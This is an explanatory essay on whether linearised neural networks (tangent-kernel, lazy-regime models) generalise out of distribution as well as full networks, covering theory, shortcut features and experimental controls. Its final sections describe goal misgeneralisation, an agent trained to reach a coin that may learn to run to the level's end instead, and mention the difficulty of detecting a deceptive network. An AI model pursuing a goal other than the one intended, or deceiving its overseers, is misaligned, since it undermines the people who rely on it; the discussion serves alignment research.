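# Do linearised neural networks generalise out of distribution as well as the full networks they approximate?

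## What a linearised network is, and what counts as out of distribution

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training by gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that most reduces the error on a set of labelled examples. As the weights in the early layers change, so do the network's features, which are the intermediate quantities that its last layer adds up to produce an output. A linearised network is a first-order approximation of the network around its initial weights. Its features are fixed, so training only adjusts how much each one contributes to the output.

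Theorists study linearised networks because the mathematics of linear models is well understood. Researchers disagree about what these networks reveal about the full network, in which all the weights and features can change during training. The question is harder to settle for inputs unlike the training data, such as photographs taken somewhere new or numbers larger than any in the training set. On such inputs, the linearised network might do about as well as the full one, worse because it lacks learned features, or even better if the full network has learned features that rely on a misleading cue.

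### The expansion

Write f(x; w) for the network's output on input x with weights w, and w₀ for the weights at which training starts (usually random, though they can come from a network that someone has already trained). The linearised network is

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The term f(x; w₀) is the output before training, and it stays fixed as the weights change. The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) is a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the output on x changes when only that weight moves. The list w − w₀ gives how far each weight has moved, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, the same approximation that replaces a curve by its tangent line. It drops every term containing a square or higher power of w − w₀.

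The trainable weights w appear only in w − w₀, which is multiplied by a gradient that doesn't depend on w, so doubling w − w₀ doubles the change in output. That gradient is generally a nonlinear function of the input x, so the output is generally nonlinear in x. For example, linearising the one-weight model f(x; w) = sin(wx) around w₀ = 1 gives sin x + (w − 1) x cos x, which is linear in w but nonlinear in x. The full model becomes sin 3x when w = 3, but the linearised model can't match that function at any w, because it can only add a multiple of x cos x to sin x.

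A linearised network is not a linear network, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) stress in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. It is linear in its weights but generally not in its input. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, mention the opposite case of deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between their layers and are linear in the input but not in the weights.

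In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) write out the fixed features for a network with one hidden layer. Hidden neuron i computes σ(uᵢ · x), where x is the input, uᵢ is the neuron's list of incoming weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The network's output is the sum of aᵢ σ(uᵢ · x) over all neurons. Differentiating the output with respect to the output weight aᵢ gives the feature σ(uᵢ · x), and differentiating it with respect to uᵢ gives aᵢ σ′(uᵢ · x) x. In both expressions, aᵢ and uᵢ are fixed at their initial values.

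Suppose σ is the ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Then σ′ is either 0 or 1, and each neuron is on for half of the input space and off for the other half. Training the linearised network can change what a neuron contributes where it is on, but can't move the boundary between the two halves. Moving these boundaries is a large part of how the full network learns features.

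The linearised network is still a large model. With N hidden neurons and d input dimensions, it has N(d + 1) features, which comes to 785,000 for 1,000 neurons and a 28 × 28 pixel image. A linear probe, meaning a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's last-layer features, would have only 1,000. Results about linear probes therefore do not necessarily hold for the full linearisation.

### The tangent kernel and kernel regression

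Suppose the network takes one gradient step on a single training example x′ with label y′, using the squared loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². The weights move by −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′; w), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. To first order, the output at some other input x then moves by

−η (f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w)

The function K is the tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In the full network, K changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights. In the linearised network, the gradients keep their values at w₀, so K stays fixed.

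It takes only a little algebra to get from here to kernel regression, an older method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. Under squared loss every gradient step adds to the weights some multiple of the training inputs' gradients. However long training lasts, then, the displacement w − w₀ is a sum of terms cᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; w₀), with one coefficient cᵢ for each training example. Put that into the expansion and the weights drop out:

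f_lin(x) = f(x; w₀) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Training ends when this expression matches every label. Let X stand for all the training inputs, y for their labels, and K(X, X) for the table of kernel values between training inputs. Matching the labels means K(X, X) c = y − f(X; w₀). Provided the table is invertible, which holds when no training input's gradient is a combination of the others', solving for c gives

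f_lin(x) = f(x; w₀) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f(X; w₀))

Training the linearised network amounts to kernel regression on the difference between the labels and the untrained network's outputs. Chizat and colleagues describe it as a kernel method with an offset equal to the initial output. Jacot and colleagues recover the part of the solution that depends on the labels by taking ridge regression, which penalises large solutions, and letting the penalty go to zero. Geometrically, of all the weight settings that fit the training data, plain gradient descent on the linearised network arrives at the one closest to the initial weights w₀.

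Lee and colleagues also give the solution for any time during training, so we can calculate the result of gradient descent without running it. The training error splits into components, one for each eigenvector of K(X, X), and each component shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is the training time. Components with small eigenvalues can take a very long time to fit.

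In this formula, the training data affect the prediction at an input x only through the similarities K(x, xᵢ), which the architecture and initial weights fix before training. If x has zero similarity to every training example, the trained linearised network returns f(x; w₀), its output before training. The full network can change its similarities as it learns, but these changes also come from the training data, so they may not help on a new kind of input.

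### Lazy and rich training

At the start of training, the full network and its linearisation always stay close, as a curve and its tangent do near the point of contact. Chizat and colleagues used the term lazy training for the less expected case where they stay close until training stops. In the lazy regime, the tangent kernel barely changes. In the rich regime, also called the feature-learning regime, the internal features change substantially, and richness is how much they change.

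Scale largely determines which regime a network is in. Chizat and colleagues set a network's initial output to zero and multiply its output by a factor α. When α is large, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to change the scaled output by a fixed amount. In the Taylor expansion, the first-order term then scales as α × 1/α, so its size stays the same, while the second-order term scales as α × (1/α)², or 1/α. At α = 100, the curvature that the linearisation ignores therefore matters about a hundred times less than at α = 1. They prove that, for a fixed training time, the distance the weights travel and the difference between the outputs of the full and linearised networks both shrink in proportion to 1/α.

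George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, use a variant that needs no zero output at the start, because it scales only the change:

f_α(x) = f(x; w₀) + α (f(x; w) − f(x; w₀))

They also divide the learning rate by α², so that a step moves the output by about the same amount for any α. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the initial weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, so large initial weights have the same effect as a large α. Sufficiently wide networks also match their linearisation under the usual random initialisation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attributes the regime of an infinitely wide network to the combination of initialisation scale, learning rate and width. The regimes are ends of a continuum, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive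 Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, for some tasks, intermediate points generalise better than either extreme. The closed-form solution above is for squared loss, but most classifiers are trained with a different loss. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) derives conditions under which wide networks stay lazy in that case too.

Papers differ in whether a larger scaling parameter means lazier or richer training. In the work of Chizat and of George, large α means lazy. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, divide the output by a factor γ and multiply the learning rate by γ², so large γ means rich and γ near zero means lazy. Their γ therefore corresponds to 1/α. A graph in which accuracy rises to the right favours lazy training if the horizontal axis is α, but rich training if it is γ.

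The word "lazy" also suggests that less changes during training than actually does. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, find that as ReLU networks get wider, the change in each hidden neuron's activation during training shrinks towards zero, but the combined change across the layer does not. They conclude that a two-way split between lazy and feature-learning networks may be too simple. That seems right as a warning about the word "features", but it doesn't affect the definition based on the tangent kernel, which is what the regression formula uses.

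### Three models with one name

Papers use "linearised" in at least three senses. One is the exact expansion of a particular finite network, which involves computing the gradients at w₀ and then training f_lin. Its kernel, which Lee and colleagues call the empirical kernel, depends on the random draw of w₀.

Another is a real network trained with a large α. It stays close to its linear expansion, although its code doesn't linearise it. George and colleagues choose it because ordinary gradient descent can train it.

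The remaining one is the infinite-width kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers grow, the randomness in the kernel averages out, leaving a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. People who use it usually run kernel regression directly, without a network.

A finite linearised network and kernel regression with the infinite-width kernel can give different answers. Jacot and colleagues plotted the tangent kernel of four-layer networks over ten random initialisations. At width 500 the kernel varied noticeably between initialisations and grew during 200 steps of training, whereas at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. A finite linearised network also includes its random initial output f(x; w₀) in every prediction, unless the experimenter removes it, while kernel regression with the infinite-width kernel normally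 leaves it out. This hardly matters near the training data, where fitting the labels cancels the offset, but the offset may remain far from the data.

The models also differ in how quickly they train. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers, VGG-11 and a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, both normally and with α = 10⁷. With the large α, test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the ResNet. Some of this gap comes from incomplete training rather than the loss of learned features, because the large-α networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images, far from the regression formula's solution, which fits every training label. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues, which makes most components of the error very slow to fit, and they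 cite another group's 77.4% for a linearised network whose architecture avoids the problem.

Experimenters who rely on a large α usually check that it worked. One check is kernel alignment, which compares the table of kernel values at the start, K₀, with the table later in training, Kₜ. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables, divided by the product of their sizes, where a table's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tables are identical up to a constant factor. Because the measure ignores that factor, it would not detect the plain growth in the kernel that Jacot and colleagues saw at width 500. The other common check measures the share of ReLUs that are on for the same inputs after training as before.

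George and colleagues tracked both, along with the alignment of the last-layer features, for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. All three stayed close to 1 throughout training at α = 100 and fell steadily at α = 1. The lazy run needed 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the ordinary run. Chizat and colleagues found that 100% of ReLU signs stayed the same at α = 10⁷, but they measured this on CIFAR-10 test images, which resemble the training images. ReLUs could still flip on inputs that are less like the training images.

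### In distribution and out of distribution

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) defines the problem using two probability distributions over inputs. Training inputs come from p(x), new test inputs come from p̃(x), and the same rule assigns the correct labels to both. A test is in distribution when p̃ equals p and out of distribution when they differ. The in-distribution gap is the full network's accuracy minus the linearised network's on an in-distribution test, and the out-of-distribution gap is the same difference on an out-of-distribution test.

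Training and test distributions can differ in many ways. The test set might contain the same images in different proportions, or inputs that the training distribution could never produce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, study only the second kind of input, which they describe as outside the support of the training distribution. A finding about one kind of shift may not apply to another, so it helps to name the shift each time. Five kinds come up repeatedly in the experiments.

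The mildest distribution shift is a change in how often each input appears. Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 handwritten 8s and 9s from the MNIST collection and altered only the probability of each image at test time. Some reweightings lowered the error and others raised it, so a test set can be out of distribution without being harder.

A broken shortcut is a change of frequencies in which a property that predicts the label in training, called a shortcut, no longer does so after the shift. A core feature determines the label both before and after the shift. In the Waterbirds photographs, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds appear against water. George and colleagues measured accuracy separately on the exceptions, such as a duck on grass. They did the same with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond,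 so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut for predicting blond hair.

The standard case for unseen symbols is Tong and Pehlevan's same-different task, in which a network must report whether two vectors are identical. Training uses a fixed list of random vectors, and every test pair uses fresh ones. The test counts as out of distribution because the training pairs combine only a finite set of symbols, and a network that has merely memorised those symbols will fail. Someone could dispute this, since the fresh vectors come from the same Gaussian distribution as the list.

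An input can be out of distribution because it combines familiar parts in a new way. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) studies inputs built from several categorical components, with some combinations missing from training. For example, a model trained on red squares, red circles and blue squares might have to label a blue circle.

The remaining kind of distribution shift is to inputs outside the training range. Xu and colleagues train networks on functions such as a quadratic inside a bounded region and examine the predictions outside it. This shift has no natural size, because the test inputs can lie just past the edge of the region or a thousand times further out. They define extrapolation error as the average loss over a chosen distribution of outside points, so the error depends on which distribution is chosen.

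## What it means for the approximation to hold in distribution and out of distribution

Saying that a linearised network does as well as the full network could mean that the two are equally accurate, or that they give the same prediction on every input. It could also mean that they do badly on the same tasks, even if one is better at all of them, or that they are equally accurate after a shift once an experimenter has matched their accuracy in distribution. Each kind of agreement can hold in distribution and fail out of distribution, or the reverse.

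### Four meanings of "as well as"

Two networks that each classify 90% of a two-class test set correctly can disagree on as much as 20% of it, because they can make mistakes on different inputs. A shift that makes the inputs one network misclassifies more common can then lower that network's accuracy without changing the other's. A shift can also remove a difference in accuracy, since both networks score 100% if the new test set contains only inputs that both classify correctly.

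Two networks that make identical predictions on a set of inputs are equally accurate on those inputs, but not necessarily on others. Theorists often measure agreement as an average over the training distribution. Misiakiewicz and Montanari, for example, describe results in which the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs is small relative to the average squared output, with both averages taken over the training distribution. Such a result also gives a bound under some distribution shifts. If no input is more than R times as likely in the test distribution as in training, the average squared difference grows by a factor of at most R, because each input counts at most R times as much. For example, if ducks on grass make up 5% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs, and nothing else about them changes, R is 10. If the training distribution could never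 produce the test inputs, there is no finite R and the average gives no guarantee.

Two networks can also disagree in distribution and agree out of distribution. This could happen if most training inputs lie near the boundary between two classes, where a small difference in output can change the predicted class, and the out-of-distribution inputs lie far to one side of it.

A full network and its linearisation can share the same ranking of tasks by difficulty and still differ greatly in in-distribution accuracy, with either one ahead. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) trained several networks and their linearisations on CIFAR-10 images with artificial labels. The labels came from the eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel at the initial weights, which are patterns over the images that the linearised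 network learns at different speeds. Both kinds of network did worse on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, but the linearised networks were much more accurate. In another series of tasks, a plane separated the two classes, and they varied its direction. The full and linearised networks again did worse on the same directions, but this time the full networks were much more accurate.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues predict the ranking of tasks by difficulty from how well each task's labels align with the kernel. They compute the alignment by averaging y(x) K(x, x′) y(x′) over pairs of inputs from a particular distribution, where y(x) is the label of x, so a ranking that is right for ordinary photographs may be wrong for shifted ones. A shift can also make both networks rank the tasks the same way. If it breaks a shortcut in one task and leaves another task alone, both networks will probably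 do worse on the first task than on the second, whichever was harder for each network before.

The remaining comparison, at matched in-distribution accuracy, separates robustness to the shift from being a better classifier in general. Suppose the full network scores 90% in distribution and 70% after a shift, while the linearised network scores 80% and 60%. An experimenter could stop training the full network when it reaches 80% in distribution, then test it on the shifted inputs. If it scores 60%, the fully trained network's advantage under the shift came with its higher accuracy in distribution. If it scores 65%, something about the full network helps with this shift in particular.

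Equal raw scores after a shift can mislead in the same way. If both networks in the example had scored 60% after the shift, the full network would have lost 30 points and the linearised network 20, so a matched comparison might well favour the linearised network. Matched networks score the same in distribution, but whether they still do out of distribution can depend on the shift.

### What the wide-network theorem covers

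The best theoretical reason to expect identical predictions on unfamiliar inputs is a theorem that Lee and colleagues proved for fully connected networks. Its conditions are:

- All hidden layers have the same width n, and the random initial weights have the usual scale for that width.
- Training uses gradient descent on the squared loss over the whole training set, with a learning rate below a threshold that depends on the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues.
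- The training inputs are bounded and all different, and the infinite-width kernel's table of values on them is invertible.
- The network's nonlinear function has a bounded slope, and the slope changes at a bounded rate.

For any fixed input x of length at most 1, the theorem bounds the difference between the outputs of the full and linearised networks at x. Once the width n is large enough, this difference stays at or below a constant times 1/√n throughout training, with probability as close to 1 as desired over the random initial weights. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the bound.

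The input x doesn't need to resemble the training data. The maximum length of 1 is mostly a choice of units, because the same argument works for any fixed maximum with a larger constant. So in the infinite-width limit, the two networks give the same prediction at any fixed input. Both predictions may be wrong, since the theorem compares the networks only with each other, not with the correct labels of new inputs.

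The proof relies on the weights moving very little. In a wide enough network, the training error shrinks exponentially, so the total distance the weights move is at most proportional to 1/√n. The gradients change in proportion to that distance, so the change in the tangent kernel is of the same order. At any input, each network's output changes at a rate equal to its kernel times the remaining training errors. Since the kernels are nearly equal and the errors shrink quickly, the two outputs stay close.

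The required width depends on the training set. One of the requirements is n ≥ (18K³R₀/λ²)², where R₀ bounds the initial training error, K bounds the gradients and how fast they change, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on the training inputs. With K and R₀ held fixed, halving λ multiplies the required width by 16. Two nearly identical training inputs are enough to make λ small.

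The theorem fixes x before drawing the weights. It doesn't cover an input that someone chooses after inspecting the trained network, and it doesn't give a single width that is sufficient for all inputs at once. It also says little about inputs of unlimited size. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input by 1,000 multiplies the outputs of both networks by 1,000, so a difference of 0.01 becomes a difference of 10. (The ReLU doesn't strictly satisfy the theorem's last condition, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1, but Lee and colleagues found close agreement in ReLU networks too.)

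The condition on the initial scale also matters. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) show in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that whether a simple two-layer linear model of width m trains in the kernel or the rich regime depends on √m times the size of its initial output. A very wide model can still train in the rich regime if its initial output shrinks faster than 1/√m as the width grows.

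Lee and colleagues' experiments mostly test the theorem in distribution. A ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images, stayed close to its linearisation on test images. The difference shrank as networks got wider and grew as the training set went from 32 to 4,096 examples. Lee and colleagues also trained 100 networks of width 8,192 on 128 examples and examined their outputs on blends of two training inputs from different classes. The mean and spread of the outputs across the 100 networks closely followed the linearisation's predictions. This is a mild shift, because every blend lies between two inputs that the networks had fitted.

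### The error at finite width

At finite width, the linearisation leaves an error. If the network is smooth in its weights, the leading part of f(x; w) − f_lin(x; w) is the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

½ (w − w₀)ᵀ H(x) (w − w₀)

H(x) is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the output at x, with one entry for each pair of weights, evaluated at w₀. The movement w − w₀ is the same for every input, but the Hessian differs between inputs, so the linearisation error can differ too. For example, if the one-weight model sin(wx) is linearised around w₀ = 1, moving the weight to 1.1 produces an error of about 0.004 at x = 1 and about 0.38 at x = 10.

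Fitting the training data forces the two networks to agree at the training inputs, but it doesn't limit the second-order term at other inputs. The networks normally finish training at slightly different weights, w for the full network and w_lin for the linearised one. To leading order, their outputs at x differ by the second-order term plus ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w_lin). If both networks have fitted the labels, these two terms cancel at every training input. They may nearly cancel at similar inputs as well, but nothing requires them to cancel at very different inputs. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a condition under which the full network has a solution close to the linearised one. That condition also concerns only how fast the gradients change at the training inputs.

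The linearisation error is not always larger on unfamiliar inputs. For example, in a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, neuron i computes σ(uᵢ · x), and each gradient step moves uᵢ by a combination of training inputs. If x is perpendicular to all the training inputs, training leaves every uᵢ · x unchanged, so the prediction at x changes only through the output weights aᵢ. The network is already linear in these weights, so at any weights reached in training the linearisation has no error at x.

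Suppose one pixel is black (zero) in all the training images. An image with only that pixel lit is very unlike the training images, but the linearisation is exact there. The two trained networks could still differ on this image, because they may have learned different output weights. In this kind of network, the linearisation error tends to be large for inputs that are unusually large in directions the training data did cover.

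### Two features that agree in training

In the rich regime, the weights move too far for a Taylor expansion to be much use, and the full network may fit the training data differently from its linearisation. A model with two input features shows this. The label equals the core feature, x₁, and the shortcut feature, x₂, always equals kx₁ in training. The model predicts b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, so it fits the training data perfectly whenever b₁ + kb₂ = 1. Infinitely many pairs (b₁, b₂) satisfy this equation, and they all give the same predictions on in-distribution inputs.

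The pair the model learns depends on how its weights produce b₁ and b₂. Woodworth and colleagues study a diagonal linear network, whose coefficients are bᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ². The trainable weights pᵢ and qᵢ all start at the same value α, so each bᵢ starts at zero. The output is linear in the input but not in the weights. Linearising this network around its initial weights gives ordinary linear regression, and gradient descent then finds the perfect fit that minimises b₁² + b₂². The full network approaches the same fit when α is large. As α shrinks towards zero, it instead approaches the perfect fit that minimises |b₁| + |b₂|.

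The two answers differ because α affects how fast each coefficient grows. With very small gradient steps, the product pᵢqᵢ stays equal to α², so bᵢ changes at a rate proportional to √(bᵢ² + 4α⁴) times the slope of the loss in bᵢ. When α is large, the square root is nearly the same for both coefficients throughout training. When α is small, it is close to |bᵢ| once bᵢ has started to grow, so a coefficient that becomes larger early in training then grows faster and accounts for most of the fit.

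Suppose the shortcut x₂ is twice the core feature x₁ in training. Lazy training gives (b₁, b₂) = (0.2, 0.4), and rich training from very small weights gives (0, 0.5). If x₂ is instead half of x₁, lazy training gives (0.8, 0.4) and rich training gives (1, 0). All four solutions are perfect in distribution, but they differ on the test input (1, 0), where the shortcut no longer tracks the core feature and the correct label is 1. When the shortcut was twice the core feature in training, the lazy model predicts 0.2 and the rich model predicts 0, so lazy training does better. When it was half, the lazy model predicts 0.8 and the rich model predicts 1, so rich training does better.

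Rich training relies entirely on whichever feature is larger, because a larger feature needs a smaller coefficient to fit the same labels. This is the best outcome if the larger feature is the core one and the worst if it is the shortcut. Lazy training always uses both features, with coefficients in the ratio 1 to k. The two regimes agree at k = 1, where both give (0.5, 0.5), so rescaling the features to the same size before training would remove the difference.

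Woodworth and colleagues also derive the exact solution for any α. For this example it reduces to b₁ = 2α² sinh(s) and b₂ = 2α² sinh(ks), where s solves b₁ + kb₂ = 1. The table gives the resulting predictions at (1, 0).

| Initial weight α | Prediction if x₂ = 2x₁ in training | Prediction if x₂ = x₁/2 in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy limit (α very large) | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.952 |
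| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.995 |
| Rich limit (α near 0) | 0 | 1 |

A different test input can reverse the ranking of tasks. At (0, 1) the correct label is 0, so the error is the size of b₂. The lazy model's error is 0.4 on a task with k = 1/2 and 0.3 on one with k = 3, so it does worse on the first. The rich model's errors on the same tasks are 0 and about 0.33, so it does worse on the second. Both models were perfect on both tasks in distribution.

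In this example, the rich and lazy models have no in-distribution gap because one equation determines every in-distribution prediction. In other problems, the rich model can do better in distribution as well when there are too few examples for lazy training. Woodworth and colleagues show that when only r of d independent input features affect the label, the rich limit needs on the order of r log d training examples to generalise well, while the lazy limit needs a number proportional to d. Real shortcuts also tend to have exceptions in the training data, so experiments with image shortcuts are a better guide to how often each regime does better in practice.

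No in-distribution test could distinguish the four solutions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well in distribution. In one case, which resembles the two-feature example but uses real data, they built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many of the variants are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. The models had similar errors on held-out British patients, but their errors varied much more on non-British patients. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135.

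*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same problem affects large neural networks, which can perform equally well in training while computing their outputs differently. The genetic models show that out-of-distribution differences can arise without any feature learning. An experiment that finds a difference between a full network and its linearisation therefore has to rule out causes other than feature learning.

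### Controls for a fair comparison

Both networks should start from the same weights, apart from any overall scaling that sets the regime. Woodworth and colleagues show that the relative sizes of the initial weights affect the lazy solution but not the rich limit. In the two-feature example with x₂ = 2x₁, doubling the initial weights attached to x₁ changes the lazy solution from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.25), so the lazy prediction at (1, 0) rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The rich limit still predicts 0 there. An experimenter could mistake this effect of the starting weights for a general property of lazy training. The untrained output f(x; w₀) can cause a similar confusion on inputs far from the data. Duplicating the hidden units with opposite signs can prevent this by making the initial output zero everywhere.

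The experimenter should also match the two networks on either training loss or in-distribution accuracy. Training both for the same number of passes through the data matches neither. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that full networks reached near-zero training loss much faster than their linearisations, though both reached their best test accuracy after about the same number of passes. Matching training loss shows how the two solutions differ when they fit the training data equally well, while matching in-distribution accuracy shows whether one network is more robust than that accuracy would suggest.

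Using a smaller training set may bring the full and linearised networks' accuracies closer together without stopping either network early. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and found that the full networks' advantage appeared mostly with larger training sets. They suggest that a network can fit a small set without moving far from its initial weights, which keeps the linearisation accurate. A comparison on small training sets may therefore miss differences that appear with larger ones.

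The length of training can change the regime. For classification with diagonal linear networks, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that long enough training reaches the rich solution even from very large initial weights. *Position* (2025) cites studies that explain grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, as a move from the lazy regime to the rich one. An experimenter who stopped training such a network before the move would be measuring the lazy regime, even if they labelled the results otherwise.

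Researchers who use a scaling factor α to make a network lazy therefore need to check that it stayed lazy during training. Tong and Pehlevan approximate the lazy limit by setting their richness parameter γ to 0.00001, but no single value keeps every network lazy for every training time. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the network and its linearisation that grows with the square of the number of steps. To keep the same guarantee over ten times as many steps, α would have to be a hundred times larger.

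*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists the usual checks, which measure changes in the weights, the set of active neurons and the tangent kernel. Under distribution shift, the kernel check should include the values K(x, xᵢ) between shifted test inputs and training inputs, because the kernel could stay almost constant on the training set and still change on the shifted inputs. Experiments that train the exact linearisation don't need this check, since its kernel can't change.

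Experiments need several random seeds because two lazy models can differ under a shift. D'Amour and colleagues analysed models with one hidden layer, with fixed random weights in the first layer and trained output weights. In the limit of many neurons, examples and input dimensions, two independent draws of the random weights gave the same in-distribution error, but their predictions were about as different as that error allowed. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one model as much as possible, roughly tripled that model's error and barely affected the other's. With one seed per regime, an experimenter couldn't tell a difference like this from an effect of feature learning. Ordinary shifts aren't chosen to be this harmful, so they may produce less variation between seeds.

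Finally, each regime needs its own tuning. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained full and linearised networks with the same standard procedure, including an initial learning rate of 0.05, but these settings may suit one network better than the other. A fairer test would search over learning rates, stopping times and weight penalties separately for each regime, with the same budget and the same in-distribution validation set. If the experimenter chose the settings using shifted data, the test would measure how well each network can adapt to a known shift, which is easier than generalising to an unknown one.

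## The view that the linearised network can stand in for the full one

The case for this view starts from the wide-network theorem, which other proofs have since extended. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved a version for ReLU networks that train until they fit the data, provided their initial output is small. It bounds the difference between the two models' outputs at one fixed test input, but with high enough probability that the bound also holds across a fixed list of exponentially many inputs. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* contains a newer theorem for a class of convex losses, where training also penalises distance from the initial weights. That bound holds for every input in the theorem's domain at once and shrinks as 1/√n in the width n, up to a logarithmic factor.

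These theorems hold even when the test inputs don't resemble the training inputs, but they require wide networks. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the necessary width grows as a power of the number of training examples. So the view also needs the empirical claim that the networks people train are close enough to the infinite-width limit for the linearisation to predict their behaviour.

### Training as a search of the tangent space

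In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this claim as a revision to the lottery ticket hypothesis. The original hypothesis came from experiments in which a large random network contained small subnetworks that, trained on their own, reached about the same accuracy as the whole network. Some people took this to mean that useful circuits are already present at the start and training only picks them out. Wentworth found this strong version implausible because there are far too many possible circuits for a random network to contain, for example, a neuron that already responds to dogs.

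Wentworth proposed that training searches the tangent space at the initial weights, which is the set of all functions that the linearised network can compute. Each training example gives one linear equation in the weight changes, with one unknown per weight. A network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples has 50,000 equations in a million unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. On Wentworth's account, training ends up near one of them. The network can learn to detect dogs even if no neuron does so at the start, as long as some weighted sum of the initial gradients does.

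One reader objected that the initial gradient mostly reflects the common examples. If 100 nearly identical examples need one output and a single unusual example needs another, the first step barely reduces the error on the unusual one. Wentworth replied that solving a set of linear equations takes many gradient steps. In the linearised network, if the two kinds of example have zero kernel similarity, the error on the common kind shrinks about 100 times as fast. After that, nearly all the remaining gradient comes from the unusual example, and the network fits that too, though stopping early could leave it unlearned.

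### Predicting which rule a network will follow

A valid stand-in would be most useful where several rules fit the training data equally well. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post from a research training programme in which Wentworth was a mentor, gives an example of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training doesn't show whether it will go to the coin or to the end of the level if the coin is somewhere else at test time.

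Both rules earn full reward in training, so the training data can't decide between them. The answer depends on the network's prior, meaning how probable each function was before the network saw any data. For a linearised network we can write this prior down. Take all the training and test inputs together, let K be the table of kernel values between them, and treat K as the covariance of a Gaussian distribution over their labels y. Then

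log P(y) = −½ yᵀ K⁻¹ y + constant = −½ Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)² / λᵢ + constant

where vᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K. A labelling is more probable if it lines up with eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. To compare two rules, we keep the training labels fixed, fill in the test labels that each rule would give, and see which complete labelling has the higher probability. This doesn't require training a network.

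For example, suppose there is one training screen, with the coin on the right and the label +1 for "go right", and one test screen, with the coin on the left. Each screen has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other. If the test label is +1, yᵀK⁻¹y is 1.33, and if it is −1, the value is 4. Going right is therefore e^1.33, or about 3.8, times as probable as going back for the coin. If the similarity between the screens were 0.1, the ratio would be only 1.2. (The real agent is harder to analyse, because its own actions determine which screens it sees, and the regression formula assumes a fixed training set.)

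The post also suggests a quicker check for shortcuts. We could compute the kernel between a picture of a lion in snow and two training pictures, a husky in snow and a lion in grass, and see which one is more similar under the kernel.

The paper expresses doubts about how far this goes. Its answer to what the prior tells us about alignment is "Unfortunately, not too much." It is hard to translate an abstract property, such as whether a network is deceptive, into statements about eigenfunctions. In the paper's example, with inputs spread evenly over an interval, most of the eigenfunctions were sine waves.

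A simple test of the method also went badly. In the comments, one of the authors described training a three-layer ReLU network on five data points, which gave a curve with an odd bump on each side of zero. At one bump the prior favoured higher values, but it kept favouring them up to about 3, though the trained network had no such spike. At the other bump it favoured a value in the wrong direction. The author suspected a mistake in the theory or the code, which seems likely, because the most probable test label under this prior is exactly the kernel regression prediction, and a wide network trained on the same points should predict something close to that.

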